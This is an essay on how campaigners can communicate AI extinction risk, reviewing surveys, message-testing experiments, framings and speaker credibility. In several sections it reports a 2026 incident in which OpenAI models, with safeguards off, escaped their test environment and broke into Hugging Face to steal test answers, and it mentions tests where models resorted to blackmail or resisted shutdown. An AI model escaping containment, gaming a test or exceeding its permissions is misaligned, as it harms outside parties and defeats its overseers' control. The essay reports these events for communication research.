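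Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by reason. One explanation could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
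|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% | 2% |

Only about 7% of the whole sample said they rejected the statement because AI would not cause extinction. The most common objection was about priorities. Many people who raised it cited the statement's own examples, saying it was unreasonable to put AI on the same level as nuclear war. Others said climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people and 28% of older people mentioned other priorities.

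Rethink Priorities points out that people who rejected the comparison might still support action on AI. The comparison may have reduced support for the statement, but it may also have made clear that the signatories meant something much worse than job losses. Only an experiment that tested the sentence with and without the comparison could show which effect was larger.

Some of these objections reflect what AI could do in 2023. One respondent wasn't worried because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation for a text message. By September 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) was describing "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in AI's autonomy, its ability to attack computer systems and its usefulness in AI research. People who said "not yet" in 2023 may well answer differently now.

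Citing the number of worried experts would not have addressed most of these people's objections, though it might have influenced those who thought AI could not cause extinction. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent is making a judgment about priorities, and can hold that view while accepting that experts are worried. Those who expected people to stay in control often said that AI does only what its makers program it to do, a factual belief that the engineer's video about shutdown tests directly challenges.

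No published experiment seems to have tested how the public responds to learning how many AI experts agree on something. Wilson's pilot included a text about experts' warnings but had no control group. After the Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed that AI existential risk should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But they had just heard a talk and a discussion, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would respond to a statement or a statistic.

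### When the accurate figure is lower than people expect

The climate message works by correcting an underestimate, but the public may be making the opposite mistake about AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios in which AI does large-scale harm. Voters considered such harms more likely and more serious than experts did, according to a summary in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), although both groups favoured regulation. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

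An accurate report of what AI researchers think could therefore make some people less worried. Communicators who want people to understand the issue should give it anyway. Campaigners who quote experts only when the experts are more worried than the audience are using them to support a message they have already chosen.

A consensus message depends on what people think experts believe, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI. The news of September 2026 may have led people to think experts see a higher risk. Axios reported that Coxon's post had passed 110 million views, far more than the 24 million Zeteo had shown. The same article listed Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction, and a list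 of people known for their warnings leaves out researchers like LeCun. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that experts agree on a figure between 10% and 25%.

Axios also noticed that people inside and outside the AI labs hear these numbers differently. Researchers can use 10% to express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would assume that Boeing had calculated that figure from tests and crash records, but no such records exist for human extinction.

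It isn't clear whose agreement should count. Climate scientists study the climate, but most AI researchers are trying to make particular systems work better. A commenter in the online discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argued that this work gives them no special skill at predicting where the field is going or how it will affect the world. They may still be the best group available, but a message should call them "AI researchers", not "experts on AI risk".

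### Sentences that are both true and informative

A sentence about expert agreement should identify the experts and what they agree on. It should also tell the audience something it doesn't already know. The table applies these criteria to sentences a campaigner might use.

| Sentence | Is it accurate? | What a listener could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts agree that AI could kill everyone." | Misleading. "Could" fits almost any probability, and some leading researchers think the risk is negligible. | Very little, and many will hear it as a forecast |
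| "In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority." | Yes | The worry is not confined to outsiders |
| "AI researchers disagree enormously about how likely catastrophe is." | Yes | No single number represents the field |
| "In a 2026 survey, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI." | Yes, if the sample and response rate go with it | Many people in the field want limits on it |
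| "AI experts broadly support regulation." | Yes, in several surveys | Experts and the public agree on this, though "regulation" may mean very little |

The sentence about slowing or stopping is probably the most informative, because people may assume that researchers want to build AI as fast as they can. It is also the closest in form to the climate message, since it gives a proportion of a defined group. But it reports a value judgment on which researchers are far from a consensus. If 88% was too low to persuade people that climate change is a crisis, "more than half" may persuade hardly anyone, and it also shows that many researchers did not choose slowing or stopping.

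Even an accurate statistic can push people toward one conclusion. Scientific American reported that half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a probability of 5% or more. Because the median was 5%, it is equally true that half gave 5% or less. The first version sounds alarming and the second reassuring, so a fair sentence includes both.

The audience may also need to know what kind of agreement it is hearing about. In research described in Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, people learned what "scientific consensus" means before hearing what most scientists think. This helped correct beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change. An explanation for AI should make clear that a survey of researchers collects their opinions, whereas the consensus on climate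 change rests on decades of measurements that point to the same conclusion.

The engineer could deal with expert opinion in a few seconds at the start of the video:

> Some of the scientists who made today's AI possible say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other equally distinguished scientists think the danger is tiny. I can't settle their disagreement, but I can show you what happened when researchers told some of these systems to shut down.

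This directs viewers to evidence they can judge for themselves instead of appealing to the authority of a united profession, which AI researchers don't have. It would also be hard for an opponent to discredit, whereas a video that began with "experts agree" could lose its credibility as soon as someone quoted LeCun.

A small organisation can test whether such an introduction improves understanding. It could ask viewers and a control group to estimate what proportion of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, and compare their answers with the survey. If the effect is as large as the 0.47 in the 27-country study, about 70 people per group would be enough to detect it, far fewer than a test of policy support would need. The control group's answers would also show whether people overestimate or underestimate researchers' concern, and so whether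 the truth is likely to worry or reassure them.

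## Choosing between extinction, everyday harms and documented incidents

A campaigner who wants independent inspectors for AI companies can give the public three kinds of reason: AI might one day kill everyone, AI is already harming workers and children, or an AI system recently did something dangerous that its makers had not intended. Americans say they find everyday harms the most compelling, but a message about jobs doesn't explain how people could lose control of AI. A real incident can show how, and in one set of focus groups, hearing about one also seemed to make catastrophe more believable.

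### Which messages people say would move them to act

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safety rules, tested messages about extinction and everyday harms in October 2025. It and its partners wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that jobs ranked highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

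The researchers used best-worst ranking, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages from a set of 18. For each question, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Forcing a choice helps distinguish between messages that many people would rate highly if asked about each one separately.

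Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once and pick the best and the worst. A simple score for each message is the number who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst, divided by 100.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

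The scores always add up to zero because each person names one best message and one worst. The table would look the same whether all four messages made people eager to act or none did.

In a hypothetical experiment on the same messages, 60% of the control group supports independent inspectors. Support is also 60% among people who read the jobs message, because they had all heard about job losses before. It is 62% among people who read the extinction message, because a few of them had never heard the argument. The jobs message would rank higher even though only the extinction message increased support. That may not be true of Seismic's messages, but a ranking can't rule it out. A campaign can use a ranking to choose which messages to test, but it needs an experiment to find out whether any of them changes minds.

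The ranking of themes also depends on how well Seismic wrote the three messages in each. One mental health message described a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Extinction is at a particular disadvantage in such a short format because hardly anyone can see from one sentence how software could kill them, whereas people readily understand how someone loses a job.

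Trippenbach and colleagues think wording is only part of the problem. They argue that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to things they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI messages. Their focus groups also complicate the case for messages about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political matter. Participants often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may be the safer choice, because all three did about equally well.

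### Whether extinction headlines distract from everyday harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from harms that are already happening. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* and the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender both made this argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

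Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

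The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

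After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons, only three of these changes remained statistically significant: the two in the top row and the +0.18 below them. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range. Five headlines about human extinction made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause it.

The −0.42 estimate is the best evidence for the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. A real effect should have appeared again in the larger June sample, but the June estimate was slightly positive, and its p-value implies a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4. That rules out a drop as large as the one in May, though not a very small one. The May sample was half British and the June sample entirely American, which might explain some of the difference.

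These ratings let people raise one concern without lowering another. Best-worst ranking would force them to choose, as a parliament must when it has time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders. A ministry with ten AI specialists, for example, can't assign all of them to both bias and extinction. The experiments give campaigners little reason to worry that an extinction message will make ordinary people indifferent to deepfakes, but they don't show how it affects a government's agenda.

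People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which makes little sense if they were picturing the death of everyone on Earth. Perhaps they judged each kind of harm by its own standard, or took "existential" risks to mean something milder. Either way, someone can rate a risk highly without having a clear idea of what it involves.

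### What longer articles about risks change

A full article might have more effect than a short headline. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a similar article on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

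On a seven-point scale, the benefits article made people's expectations of AI 0.40 points more positive, and the risks article made them 0.80 points more negative. The risks article increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the benefits article did not reduce that support. A message about risk can therefore make people much more pessimistic about AI without making them much more supportive of regulation, perhaps because so many of them already supported it.

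The risks article also reduced people's confidence that science can overcome problems. The drop was 0.22 points, about the same size as the increase in support for regulation. Campaigners who rely on scientists for evidence have reason to check for this effect in their own tests.

The true effects may be smaller than these. Palm and colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but they couldn't do the same in the control group, which had no article to read. The article groups therefore contained a larger share of patient readers. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave only one sentence for each side. According to Palm and colleagues, 55% of people who read that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read neither sentence. That three-point difference is about the usual effect of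 a short political message.

Some critics think phrases such as "the model decides" lead people to overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They gave participants seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half the texts used humanlike terms, such as nobody fully understanding "how they think", where the other half referred to "the mechanisms" behind the systems. The wording made little or no difference to what 718 readers thought about AI's social impact, the danger of losing control of it, or who is to blame when it causes harm.

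Communicators still have a reason to avoid humanlike wording, because "the model wanted to escape" attributes a motive to the model when the evidence may show only what it did. But an occasional "the model decided" in a video about AI risk probably won't mislead people much, at least on a single viewing.

Hou and colleagues gave 97 other people a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from a review of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings, and a company report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Readers' views of AI's effect on society became more negative by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The researchers used the packet to check that reading could change opinions at all, not to test framing, so they compared readers' answers before and after, without a control group.

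This comparison is misleading for loss of control because the statements after the reading were different and went further. One statement beforehand was that AI can influence people's opinions, while one afterwards was that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell from 3.21 to 3.07 among Doomsday readers, but this doesn't show that the warnings reassured them. Agreement fell in every group, by about 0.35 points among people who had read neutral texts on language models and by about 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems.

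The packets were assigned at random, so the readers of the neutral texts are a rough control group. Compared with them, Doomsday readers were afterward about 0.2 to 0.6 points more inclined to think that people might lose control. With so few readers, the smaller figure could be due to chance.

The loss of confidence in testing is also larger by the same comparison, at about 0.5 points, because confidence rose slightly among the other readers. Using frightening material to argue for mandatory safety tests could therefore weaken the argument, since the audience may conclude that tests don't work. The message should explain what a good test can catch and what it can miss.

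### How a real incident changed the focus groups

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit flaws in software. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. Instead of solving the test, the AI escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its own system was responsible. Because both companies have confirmed the attack, it is unusually well documented.

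*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate damage was limited, though similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In late August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice trouble, starting in May (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

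The research firm Engagious happened to be running focus groups on AI messages at the time. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August.

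The July script began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then argued that catastrophe was a serious possibility because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, Engagious replaced their warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

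This result is promising, but the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no participant numbers and describes no control group. It also changed several parts of the script at once. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change might have made participants more receptive. The account of the attack might also have worked simply because it was new to them, in which case it will work less well as more people hear about it.

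In July, the participants favoured the six policies that Engagious described, including a kill switch and mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked specific measures better than the general idea of "more regulation". A campaign for only these policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone, but a campaign for something more drastic, such as a long halt to AI development, probably does.

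An incident can also mislead people. In August, participants mentioned the science fiction films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. OpenAI's models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and nothing suggests that they meant to harm anyone. The attack shows that AI can pursue a task in a way its developers did not intend and get past the barriers around it. The claim that a future system could do this on a scale that nobody could reverse is still a forecast, and experts disagree about it as much as before.

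Details of a recent incident can also change quickly. The groups heard about a model that escaped, and a week after the last session, investigators were describing hundreds of agents. Anyone using the story should take the details from the latest investigation and give its date.

### Strategy or candour

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction themselves, but they want campaigners to lead with everyday harms. In their view, politicians act on issues that voters care about. Three years of extinction warnings have not made voters care enough about AI, they argue, but concerns about jobs and children might. If public pressure then produces safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, they expect the same measures to help prevent catastrophe. They compare this to the way separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

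Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches as part of their evidence that extinction warnings failed. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But searches measure curiosity, which may not last, as they admit. Their argument also predates the events of 2026. Coxon's post drew a huge audience, so extinction can evidently get attention, though that attention has not made AI a top issue for many voters.

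They also say the weakest point in their plan is that public anger about chatbots and teenagers might produce only parental controls or age limits, which would do nothing about an AI system that escapes from a laboratory. They want campaigners to prevent this by presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules.

Other campaigners prefer to state their gravest concern directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did so in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard event on AI existential risk was a discussion of this book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The newcomers' reaction is encouraging for Yudkowsky and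 Soares, but only 89 self-selected people completed the surveys both before and after the event.

Wilson also favours explaining catastrophic risk directly. In his pilot, 52% of those who read a three-minute analogy about superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of regulation. Given the pilot's design, the figures show little more than that a direct explanation didn't put most readers off. *Big bang, low bar* defends public discussion of extinction against the *Nature* editorial. As its title suggests, a danger can be large enough to deserve discussion even when the evidence for it is thin.

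Whether it is honest to lead with everyday harms depends on what the speaker believes. Hanna and Bender think that present harms matter more than speculation about the end of humanity, so they give their real reasons when they lead with those harms. Campaigners who worry most about extinction but talk only about chatbots and children mislead their audience about why they are asking for inspectors, even if everything they say is true. That audience may not support what the campaign asks for next.

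It is also risky for a campaign to conceal that it is motivated by concern about extinction. Seismic published its strategy, so it isn't hiding it, but an opponent can quote that paper against any campaign that follows the strategy without mentioning extinction. Parents who joined a campaign to protect their children might feel used.

The strategic case for staying silent about extinction is also weaker than it seems, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduce concern about everyday harms. A campaigner can begin with risks to children, which account for most of the audience's concerns, and add one honest sentence about extinction. Some listeners will find that sentence far-fetched, and no experiment has measured how much support the campaigner would lose by including it. But it would let the audience know what the campaigner wants and why.

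### Whether worry about jobs leads to understanding

Fear of losing a job to AI and fear of losing control of AI rest on almost opposite assumptions. An employer replaces staff with AI because it does what the employer wants, whereas losing control means that AI does something people don't want and can't stop. A perfectly obedient AI could put more people out of work than an unreliable one, because employers would trust it with more tasks. Someone who has thought hard about job loss may therefore know nothing about loss of control.

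Hoes and Gilardi's data also suggest that worry about existential risks is separate from worry about immediate ones. In their factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, questions about the two kinds of risk fell into different groups. One worry could still lead to the other, but campaigners shouldn't assume that it will.

Engagious made a similar assumption, which seems to have been wrong. It expected that addressing people's current concerns first would make a script credible enough for them to believe its later warnings. The July script covered jobs and children before catastrophe, but conservatives still weren't convinced. Their everyday worries did not extend to catastrophe until the script included a real attack.

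Some everyday harms are better starting points than job losses for explaining loss of control. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, it does something its makers had tried to prevent. A speaker can explain that companies shape a model's behaviour by training, that they can't foresee everything it will do, and that the same problem becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Job losses don't illustrate this problem, so a speaker who cares about them should discuss wages and retraining, and explain loss of control separately.

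### One message in three framings

These three messages all make the same request. The first uses the extinction framing:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that can outthink people at almost everything. Nobody has a reliable way to make sure these systems do what we want, or to stop them if they don't. Some leading scientists fear that such systems could kill everyone. Others think the danger is tiny. We think it is too serious to leave to the companies. Independent inspectors should check the most advanced AI systems before and after release.

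The everyday version could read:

> Some employers are using AI to do work they used to pay people for. Children are telling chatbots things they don't tell their parents, and in 2025 a family sued an AI company after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. Parents shouldn't have to find out for themselves which products are dangerous. Independent inspectors should check the most advanced AI systems before and after release.

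And the version based on an incident:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack, with their safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into another company's computers to steal the test answers. Nobody had told them to do this. The damage was limited, but a more capable system could do far more. Independent inspectors should check the most advanced AI systems before and after release.

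| Framing | What a viewer could learn | What a viewer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Why some scientists are worried, and that others disagree | That AI must hate people to be dangerous, as in films |
| Everyday harms | That AI products may already be hurting people | That inspectors would protect jobs |
| Incident | How AI pursued a task in a way its makers did not intend | That AI in ordinary use often breaks out and attacks companies |

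The message about everyday harms fits the policy request least well. Inspectors could check how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, but a model could pass every inspection and still replace accountants. The sentence about jobs would probably do well in a best-worst ranking, but it should be cut because it gives no reason for the policy.

The extinction version states the largest concern, but viewers have to trust the speaker because they can't check any of it. The incident version gives them a date, a company and a sequence of events. It also shows why inspectors are needed before release, since OpenAI had not yet released the model it was testing. But it leaves out extinction, so a campaigner whose main concern is extinction should add a sentence such as "Some scientists fear that a future system could escape in a way nobody can reverse, and that it could kill us all."

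For an audience that knows little about AI, the incident with that extra sentence looks like the best choice. It explains loss of control through a real event, and it doesn't hide what the speaker fears. This judgment relies on indirect evidence, because none of these experiments compared all three framings.

A campaign could compare the three messages by showing each to 400 people and an unrelated message to another 400. At the price Wilson paid for each of his recruited readers, that would cost about $2,500. The campaign could ask everyone whether they support inspectors, and then ask them to explain in their own words how people might lose control of an AI system. Markers who don't know which message each person saw would check whether that person explained that an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend, and that its makers may be unable to stop it.

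## Choosing who speaks

A campaign's message about inspectors could come from a professor, a chief executive, a priest or a bereaved parent. When researchers keep the words the same and change only the speaker, it usually makes little difference, at least if both speakers are respectable. This is true even though Americans say they trust these kinds of people to very different degrees. Avoiding a speaker the audience distrusts probably matters more than finding the ideal one.

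### What makes a speaker credible

Researchers usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* defines expertise as the ability to know the truth about a topic. Trustworthiness is the audience's judgment of whether the speaker wants to tell that truth or distort it for personal gain. In focus groups on medicines, some people treated drug companies as the official source, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they seemed impartial. An AI company has the same problem because it knows the most about its own models but also has the most money at stake in them.

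*The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of health claims on social media and found that experts were only slightly more persuasive than ordinary users. The standardised effect was 0.20, or about 8 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 15 points. Many of the studies measured only how credible a post or its author seemed, and people can find a post credible without changing their minds.

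Expertise can make a speaker less credible when it clashes with the setting. In one study of TikTok videos about depression, viewers rated a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom as more credible than a smartly dressed clinical psychologist.

An audience can also think a speaker is clever but not honest. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* describes a small experiment in which readers judged experts who used a lot of jargon to be more expert, but less honest and less well-meaning. If the engineer in the video about shutdown tests talks about "agentic evaluations", viewers may be impressed but trust the engineer less.

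Speakers can seem more honest by admitting what they don't know. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), a research plan that reviews earlier experiments, reports that people trusted fictional scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. In another experiment, participants tended to see scientists as more expert when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. But people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message about the need to change policies or personal behaviour. A scientist who explains a test and then demands a law could also lose some trust, so a campaign might ask someone else to make the demand.

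The evidence on shared values is less clear. People may trust a speaker from their own church or party because they expect that person to care about the same things. But one experiment reviewed in the megastudy plan found that messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists. A speaker who actually holds an audience's values might earn more trust than a tailored message does.

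Speakers should be more believable when they argue against their own interest, because the audience can't dismiss what they say as self-serving. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read the views of a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones. Students' reactions to an invented criminal are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for an AI company's chief executive.

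### The same words from different speakers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the speaker matters for messages about AI. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy in buildings, and two read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. The texts in each pair were nearly identical, except that one cited scientists and the other cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

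Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Text | Citing scientists | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI could save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered far more than the messenger. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge, and chance could easily produce one such result among so many. The discussion section's statement that the messenger "generally did impact" the effects seems to be missing a "not", since it contradicts the abstract and the results.

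Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly affect that change, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

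The choice of speaker could still matter despite these results. Neither experiment tested speakers who were famous, had a bad reputation or had a large financial stake in the issue. Participants also had the whole argument in front of them and could judge it for themselves.

The choice of speaker matters more when one of the alternatives is less credible. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which more credible sources changed attitudes more than less credible ones, with a standardised effect of 0.35 to 0.42 immediately after the message, or roughly 14 to 16 points. The size of the effect depended on how much people already knew and how soon the researchers measured it. The paper also describes an experiment in which an invented article about superfoods changed attitudes more when readers thought it came from a respected German newspaper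 than from a tabloid.

Most of these experiments also leave out the speaker's influence on who pays attention. Coxon's post about extinction probably spread so widely because he had just resigned from Anthropic, and the same words from a stranger might have reached a few dozen people. A speaker can therefore greatly affect how many people see a message, even if the message would be just as persuasive coming from someone else.

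### Conservative speakers on climate change

In 2019 Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested speakers they had chosen to appeal to Republicans. According to an article in The Journalist's Resource on their 2021 paper, they randomly chose postal areas in two politically competitive districts, in Missouri and Georgia, and ran video ads there for a month. The videos featured Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian and climate scientist; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a think tank. People in the chosen areas received an average of about seven videos each. The researchers then surveyed 800 people in those areas and 800 elsewhere.

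| Belief about global warming | Republicans without videos | Republicans with videos | Democrats without videos | Democrats with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | – | – |

These differences are large for a field experiment, since most field experiments find effects of 3 points or less. Careful targeting may partly explain them. According to the news site Grist, the campaign used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change, who are easier to persuade, and showed them the videos as often as possible. With only 540 Republicans in the final survey, chance could also explain much of the 7-point difference in the first row, though probably not the 16-point difference in the last.

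The experiment can't show that the speakers caused the change, because nobody saw the same scripts read by liberals. The speakers also made different arguments. Keys, for example, talked about the threat rising seas pose to military bases. If the videos worked because Republicans identified with the speakers, Democrats should have responded less, but the differences among Democrats were almost as large in the two rows where both figures are available. The experiment is still useful evidence that a campaign with conservative speakers can reach Republicans with accurate climate science.

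A similar campaign on AI could hire a retired general to explain the attack on Hugging Face. To find out whether the general helps, it would need a second version in which someone else reads the same script.

### Quotations without names

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against blocking state AI laws. It asked voters whether they agreed with quotations from five prominent people.

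| Source of the quotation | What it said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
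| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Toscano and Stone hid the speakers' names, so the voters were judging only the words. The result therefore doesn't show that the Pope is nearly twice as persuasive as Andreessen. Few people will object to moral discernment, whereas agreeing with Andreessen's sentence means accepting that developing AI is a duty. The survey also measured only agreement, not whether the quotations changed anyone's mind.

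A campaign could test each speaker by showing all participants the same statement and telling a randomly chosen half who said it. If 60% agree with the Pope's sentence without his name and 66% agree with it when they know it is his, his name adds 6 points. This method requires no deception, unlike attributing the Pope's words to Andreessen.

### Independent scientists and company employees

University researchers are the best default choice for explaining test results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents trusted AI researchers at universities most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

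One in five people trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so people who worry about AI won't necessarily believe scientists who share their concern. People who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

Scientists who work on AI also have a worse reputation than other scientists, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. Perhaps people associate them with AI companies, which fund some university research. A professor who appears in a campaign video should therefore say who funds the research before an opponent does.

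Employees know things that outsiders can't, and they may risk their careers by speaking. In July 2026, 1,171 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signers worked at competing companies, so the letter is hard to explain as an advertisement for one of them. But signing in such a large group was probably less risky for each person than speaking alone, and many employees own shares that would gain value if the public came to think AI was extremely powerful.

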